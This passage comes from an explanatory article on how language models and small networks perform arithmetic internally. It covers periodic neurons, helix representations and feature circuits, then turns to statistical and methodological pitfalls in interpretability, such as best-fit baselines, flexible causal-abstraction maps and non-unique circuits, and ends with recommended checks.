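Their main evidence is patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into its run on another. They copied a few directions in layer 18 that an optimisation procedure had identified as carrying the answer. When they patched from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Across all the months questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March but produced different numbers after patching,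 so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12 by layer 18. The circle of months doesn't reliably appear at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25.

Addition in layer 18 depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer only cut it to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point in every cycle, which would explain why the model sometimes answers 114 instead of 14.

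Feucht and colleagues plotted each neuron's responses on a heatmap, with the starting month, day or hour as the row and the number of steps to add as the column. The patterns match across tasks. For example, one period-10 neuron responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00.

Each of Llama's neurons computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smooth variant of ReLU and multiplies the result by the other. This lets it multiply a function of a by a function of b directly, an advantage over the ReLU neurons in small networks. How the ReLU neurons in the modulo-113 transformer performed this step remained unexplained. On the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons seem to work this way, with one sum depending on the starting point and the other on the number of steps. In one period-5 neuron, the first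 sum responds to starting points that are multiples of 5, and the second to numbers of steps that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

Such a neuron doesn't compute a + b modulo 5 by itself. It responds to six hours after 15:00 but, if the description is exact, not to seven hours after 14:00, although both sums are 21. Feucht and colleagues also plotted each neuron's average activation for every sum. These averages are periodic, but they would be for any neuron with the same period in both inputs, whether or not it depended on the sum. The group as a whole provides better evidence. Scaling each neuron's output weights by its activation and adding the results across neurons gives a vector that points to the right place on the period-5 circle.

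Neurons with short periods seem to separate neighbouring answers. Two of the 28 neurons respond to parity, and zeroing just those two shifted probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

The researchers could also change the answer by moving the internal state to a different position on the circles, but only if they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the study, acknowledges that the need for this enlargement leaves the account incomplete. Nobody has explained how later layers turn 14 into February.

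### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had already reported the circles in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. In their account, each model represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix because a line combined with one circle is a helix.

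To test it, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's internal state with various approximations of the right one. They measured how much this raised the right answer's logit, taking the best layer for each:

| What replaced the internal state | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The actual state for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix (a line and four circles) | 7.21 |
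| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The top nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix retained about 86% of the full effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, which rules out the explanation that nine functions can fit anything. The helix did worse than principal components on three other tasks, including integer division, so the models probably represent numbers in additional ways.

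Kantamneni and Tegmark plotted neuron pre-activations in GPT-J over a and b and found that they varied periodically with a, b and a + b. They fitted each of the most important neurons with a formula with linear and periodic terms. Patching in the fitted values gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. In layers 14 to 18 the neurons mostly read a and b separately, and from layer 19 onwards they mostly read a + b.

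In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that multiplies cosines and sines. The helix for a + b shows that the model has computed the sum in periodic form, but they acknowledge that a pizza-like circuit could produce the same helix.

### Features on a grid of operands

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute network to reproduce the outputs of the model's neuron layers using units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They analyzed features instead of neurons because features tend to be easier to interpret.

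An "operand plot" is a heatmap of a feature's activity on all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99. Diagonal stripes indicate a feature that depends on the sum, and a regular grid of dots indicates one that depends on the last digits of both numbers. Tracing the computation of 36 + 59 revealed two parallel paths. One combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5", and the other combines "about 36" and "about 60" into "the sum is about 92". Together these give 95.

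The intermediate features work like entries in an addition table. The model needs them because a single feature can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, for the same reason that a single ReLU neuron can't pass the translation test. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92.

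A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), found the "6 plus 9" feature active in text with no written sum. For example, it helps predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959. Replacing it with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is used for addition in general, although the substitute network reproduces the model imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

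### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had proposed a different reading. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to explain most of its correct answers.

Nikankin and colleagues found many kinds of pattern in their heatmaps of neurons. Some neurons respond to even numbers or particular remainders, others when a number or the result falls in a certain range, and others when both inputs are equal. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of many plausible answers, and the combined increase is largest for the correct answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

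Of the important neurons, 91% matched such a type, meaning that the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped sufficiently with those the type predicts. With so many candidate patterns, some matches could be accidental, so the ablations are stronger evidence. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy, initially 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that type should help with, and by less on other prompts.

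### What separates the two readings

The two accounts agree about many neurons. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 can be described as either a remainder heuristic or a wave of period 10 with a threshold. The ablations don't distinguish between the accounts either, since under both, removing the neurons that respond to a prompt should hurt performance on that prompt.

Range neurons can be hard to distinguish from periodic ones when the inputs are small. Between 0 and 99, a wave of period 100 has only one peak, so a neuron that is active near the peak looks exactly like a range detector. Testing larger numbers can distinguish the two, because the wave would peak again 100 later. Kantamneni and Tegmark used inputs only up to 99, but Nikankin and colleagues allowed numbers up to 1,000. If the subtraction neuron with a range of 150 to 180 followed a wave of period 100, it should also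 respond around 50 to 80 and 250 to 280. They describe only the one range, which favours their reading of that neuron as a range detector.

Ameisen and colleagues found further exceptions to the helix, including features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which simple waves don't describe. But they also regard their rough and precise paths as versions of the helix method. The strongest evidence against a loose collection of rules is how Llama's neurons combine. The period-5 group produces a vector that points to the right remainder, which a loose collection of rules would not have to do.

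These findings are compatible if the models use periodic groups for much of addition and also use other rules. The heuristics account also covers multiplication and division, for which there is much less evidence of periodic circuits. In the study by Nikankin and colleagues, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, so an explanation of addition may not apply to the others.

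### What the small-network methods lose

Researchers can check a small network exhaustively. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), for example, took a Fourier transform over every pair of inputs in models trained on synthetic modular arithmetic. Keeping only the average activation and five Fourier components preserved the solution. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that predicted pre-activations almost perfectly matched measured ones in a model trained on modular addition with variables.

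A language model accepts any text, so even a complete operand plot covers only one way of phrasing the problem and would miss the citation example. Many neurons also have several unrelated functions, so an ablation that damages arithmetic may damage other abilities too, and a neuron's activity on sums may be a poor guide to its activity elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers studied features for this reason, but their findings may describe the substitute network instead of the model.

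There is also no group table from which to predict which functions will appear. Ordinary addition has no modulus, and the periods 2, 5 and 10 reflect how people write numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period 100 partly because our number system is decimal. The translation test still works on a grid of sums, but it can only show whether a group of neurons has computed the sum, not which algorithm they used.

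### Later results

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that periodic number embeddings are weak evidence by themselves. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text step by step, had a stronger period-10 peak than a transformer trained on the same text. But a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings no better than chance. On the transformer's embeddings, the probe scored 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. This doesn't undermine the patching experiments, which tested whether the models use the periodic structure.

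*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) extended the heuristics account to arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. In three Llama 3 models, a small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model failed in one format but succeeded in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, a probe can already read the answer in the layers where these neurons lie, so the copied activations may simply have carried the answer over. The study also sorted neurons into the types that Nikankin and colleagues had defined, which leaves open whether some of the range neurons are periodic with long periods.

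The detailed circuit studies cover models released in 2024 or earlier, and they mostly test numbers that the model reads as a single unit. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model such as Gemma 2, which reads each digit separately, must use extra steps to combine the digits.

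## Patterns that mislead, and the checks that expose them

Several plots and measurements of these networks pointed to one conclusion until a further check changed it:

| Pattern seen | First reading | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Fourier spectrum for multiplication modulo 113 | No Fourier algorithm | Reorder the numbers by powers of a generator | Most neurons follow one frequency |
| Diagonal stripes in a ReLU neuron's heatmap (no attention) | The neuron depends only on a + b | Translation test | No such neuron passes unless it is constant |
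| Numbers embedded on circles | The network adds angles | Compare logits at different values of a − b | With fixed attention, it averages points instead |
| Looping curves on two principal components | An unfamiliar algorithm | Plot two components of different frequency | The same curves appear |
| Permutation weights in one irrep | Matrix multiplication | Sort the inputs by coset | The weights are constant on large cosets |
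| Logits that resemble characters | Matrix multiplication | Count shared cosets | Coset tests can give the same logits, up to a constant |
| Lower loss with absolute value than with ReLU | Coset tests | Repeat modulo 53, which has no useful cosets | The effect has the same direction |
| Coset probes no better than irreps | No coset circuit | Look at which subgroups the probes covered | Only normal ones, which could hardly show a difference |
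| Period-10 peaks in number embeddings | The model tracks last digits | Probe for the last digit | An LSTM with strong peaks scores at chance |

Apart from axis order, which caused the first mistake, a few general faults lie behind most of these cases.

### The best of many fits

Labelling a neuron with its best frequency modulo 113 means trying 56 frequencies and keeping the one that fits best, which will look better than average even if the weights are noise. Suppose the 113 values of L are independent draws from a normal distribution. Subtracting their mean leaves 112 dimensions, which split into 56 planes, one for the cosine and sine of each frequency. The squared length of L's projection onto each plane follows an exponential distribution.

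Imagine 56 such alarms, each with an average wait of one minute. On average, the first rings after 1/56 of a minute, because any of the 56 can be first. The next takes another 1/55 of a minute, and so on, until the last remaining alarm takes a full minute. The longest wait therefore averages

1/56 + 1/55 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 4.61 minutes.

This sum is the 56th harmonic number, about 4.61. The 56 waits add up to 56 minutes on average, and the longest wait's share of the total is statistically independent of the total, so that share averages 4.61/56, or 8.2%. The best frequency of a random function therefore explains 8.2% of the variance on average, compared with 1.8% for a frequency chosen in advance.

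The same calculation gives much higher baselines for small moduli:

| Modulus | 7 | 11 | 23 | 59 | 113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of frequencies | 3 | 5 | 11 | 29 | 56 |
| Average share of the best frequency | 61% | 46% | 27% | 14% | 8% |

A neuron with 60% of its variance at one frequency would be unremarkable modulo 7 but extraordinary modulo 113. Picking the best neuron as well as the best frequency raises the baseline further. Among 512 random functions modulo 113, the highest share of variance at a single frequency would typically be about 18%. Trained networks far exceed such baselines. In Yip and colleagues' main network modulo 59, most neurons exceed 96%, and a random function would have less than one chance in 10³⁷ of doing so.

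Coset fits need a further allowance for the number of free values, which varies by subgroup. Replacing a function by its average on each coset uses one free value per coset, so smaller subgroups, which have more cosets, fit noise more closely. For a subgroup with k cosets in a group G of |G| elements, the fit explains on average (k − 1)/(|G| − 1) of a random function's variance. In the group of permutations of five objects, the subgroup that fixes one object has five cosets, and its fit explains about 3%. A two-element subgroup has 60 cosets, and its fit explains about 50%. There are 25 two-element subgroups, each with left and right cosets, and the best of those 50 fits would explain roughly 64% of the variance in pure noise.

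To correct for the free values, a researcher can divide the sum of squares left within the cosets by |G| − k, and the total sum of squares by |G| − 1, before comparing them. The ratio then averages 1 for noise, whatever the subgroup. This doesn't correct for the search, but shuffling a neuron's values among the group elements and repeating the whole search corrects for both.

In a famous example of this fault from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recreates the effect with a randomly initialised BERT, an untrained language model. It correlates every principal component of every layer with whether the review was positive, using 300 sentences from film reviews, and some correlations pass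 the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for the number of tests removes such results, but it doesn't remove effects that are much larger than chance yet no larger than in a randomised network.

### Descriptions that fit anything

Since irreps can express any function on a group, a decomposition into irreps is informative only if a few of them dominate. Similar flexibility is a problem for experiments that try to match a network to an algorithm. These experiments often rely on causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if some map links its internal states to the algorithm's variables and changes to either have matching effects. Researchers usually allow only linear maps. To test a match, they patch the part of the network that supposedly holds a variable and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

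Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any network can match any algorithm for the task perfectly, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states. The state then identifies the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute any variable the algorithm needs. A random permutation network probably produces different activations for nearly all of its 14,400 input pairs, so such a map could extract either the matrix ρ(ab) or the results of 25 coset tests from them.

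They confirmed this on language models that had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Flexible maps reached 100% agreement with the algorithm even when the models had random weights. The maps also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. Simpler maps were enough later in training, which suggests that a map's complexity is worth reporting along with its accuracy. Restricting the maps to linear ones does not fully solve the problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites neuroscientists who disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive.

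### What a figure leaves out

Figures usually show the clearest neurons. In the modulo-113 transformer, single-frequency formulas fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well. A figure showing five of those 433 would not reveal that the formulas did not fit the other 79 well.

The choice of inputs can mislead too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes a neuron whose most strongly activating sentences seemed to share a simple theme in one collection of text, but a different theme in another. This happened partly because each collection covered only a narrow slice of English. A plot of a neuron's activation against a, with b held fixed, has a similar weakness. When b is fixed, a and a + b differ only by a constant, so any wave in a also looks like a wave in a + b.

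A two-dimensional plot of activations can also make a torus look like a ring or a disc. The torus forms when the inputs have separate phases, and its coordinates are cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb. All four have the same variance, so any two perpendicular directions capture exactly half of the total, and small imbalances in the network determine which two are the top principal components. The plot shows a ring if these are the two coordinates for a, and the filled disc of the pizza circuit if they are the sums cos ωa + cos ωb and sin ωa + sin ωb. Reporting the share of variance in the plot would reveal the problem, because it would be about 50% for the torus and nearly 100% for a real disc.

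Friedman and colleagues tested such simplifications in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the internal states by reducing their dimensions or grouping them into clusters. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of input, but matched them less closely on inputs that required the model to generalise. On a small group, a researcher can avoid this gap by testing every pair of elements, but a simplification that works for every pair may still fail when an intervention puts the network into a state that no input produces.

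Later work found related problems in newer methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a larger set of rarely active features, find apparently interpretable features in random transformers. Experiments that change the network can also mislead, because replacing activity along chosen directions can change a model's answer by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

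### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of evidence pick out a single explanation. They trained networks on logical functions such as exclusive-or, keeping the networks small enough to enumerate every candidate. They tried two strategies, and neither gave a unique answer. The first was to find a circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. For one exclusive-or network, they found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit. The second was to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that matched it. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched it in several places.

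The sign neurons in the permutation networks, which in effect compute an exclusive-or, show how this can happen. If s and t are the signs of a and b, the four types of neuron form two pairs:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) = 1 + st

ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(−s + t) = 1 − st

Either pair alone determines st, the sign of ab, if an output bias cancels the 1. So there are two separate circuits, and each fits both the matrix and the coset descriptions.

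Having several circuits may be harmless if they all carry out the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Pythia language models with a task that required copying an earlier token. They extracted 75 circuits, some with rare tokens and others with common ones. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method told the rules apart.

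Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the inputs and got a less reassuring result. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, using the same name-completion task as Sutter and colleagues, and 7,561 of them yielded a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The two most common descriptions placed the behaviour in the early layers (41% of circuits) and in the late layers (28%), and the circuits did not behave interchangeably. A third of the circuits contained only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, so some of the disagreement probably comes from comparing fragments with fuller circuits. Two circuits of equal size still disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The study covers one model and one task, but it shows that the tolerance Makou and colleagues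 found for different inputs may not extend to different methods.

Spare capacity makes alternative circuits more likely. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that small networks trained on logical tasks had many more equivalent circuits when their hidden layers were wider. Methods that encourage sparse weights were only weakly linked to uniqueness. A permutation network with 128 neurons has plenty of spare capacity, since a complete circuit for the standard irrep needs only 25.

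Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured redundancy in three small language models, using questions with an intermediate step, such as identifying Simba before answering "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate answer. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preference on its own.

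In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that affected a model's answers about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had little effect, because the neurons were almost equally active for every question. So the neurons helped the model answer, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital.

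Nobody has a general solution to non-uniqueness, and some of it may be unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that two interpretations can be compared only at a fixed level of detail, and that one circuit will have different interpretations at different levels. Without a fixed level, any two networks with the same outputs would count as using the same algorithm. The torus-to-circle proposal for modular addition also had this problem.

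### Which checks to run, and what they can establish

1. Repeat the analysis on untrained networks and on networks that have only memorised their examples. If the pattern appears there too, it is no evidence of a general algorithm. In the calibration run modulo 113 for the dihedral and dicyclic comparison, the spectrum was nearly flat while the network was memorising, although one frequency that later dominated was already slightly ahead. A clear difference from these baselines ties a pattern to generalisation, but the network might still not use it.

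2. Measure every neuron, in networks trained from several seeds, and report the ones that don't fit. This establishes how common a property is but not how the neurons work together. In the permutation networks that Wu and colleagues trained, neurons of the expected kind did not always form the proposed circuit.

3. Write down a prediction before intervening. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. This makes it harder to present a failed prediction as a success. A successful prediction supports an account only to the extent that its rivals predict something else, which was the weakness of the sign-reversal tests on permutation networks.

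4. Choose an intervention on which the rival accounts disagree. For permutations of five objects, one candidate starts with a rotation Q of the standard irrep's four-dimensional space. The researcher changes the weights so that ρ(a) becomes Qᵀρ(a), ρ(b) becomes ρ(b)Q and ρ(c) becomes Qᵀρ(c)Q. Multiplying the first two gives Qᵀρ(ab)Q, which is the new matrix for the right answer, so a network that can multiply arbitrary matrices should still work. For most rotations, however, L and R would no longer be constant on cosets, and the coset tests should fail. If accuracy survived, that would be strong evidence against coset tests. If it collapsed, the network might still multiply matrices by a method that only works for particular entries. An intervention can only decide between accounts that make definite predictions, and a third account may predict the same result as the winner.

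5. Use the explanation to prove a lower bound on accuracy. If a compact proof gives a high bound with less work than testing every input, the explanation captures enough of the weights to account for the network's accuracy. It doesn't show that the explanation is the only one, or that it also accounts for the network's confidence. A low bound may mean that the explanation is wrong or only that the proof is too pessimistic.
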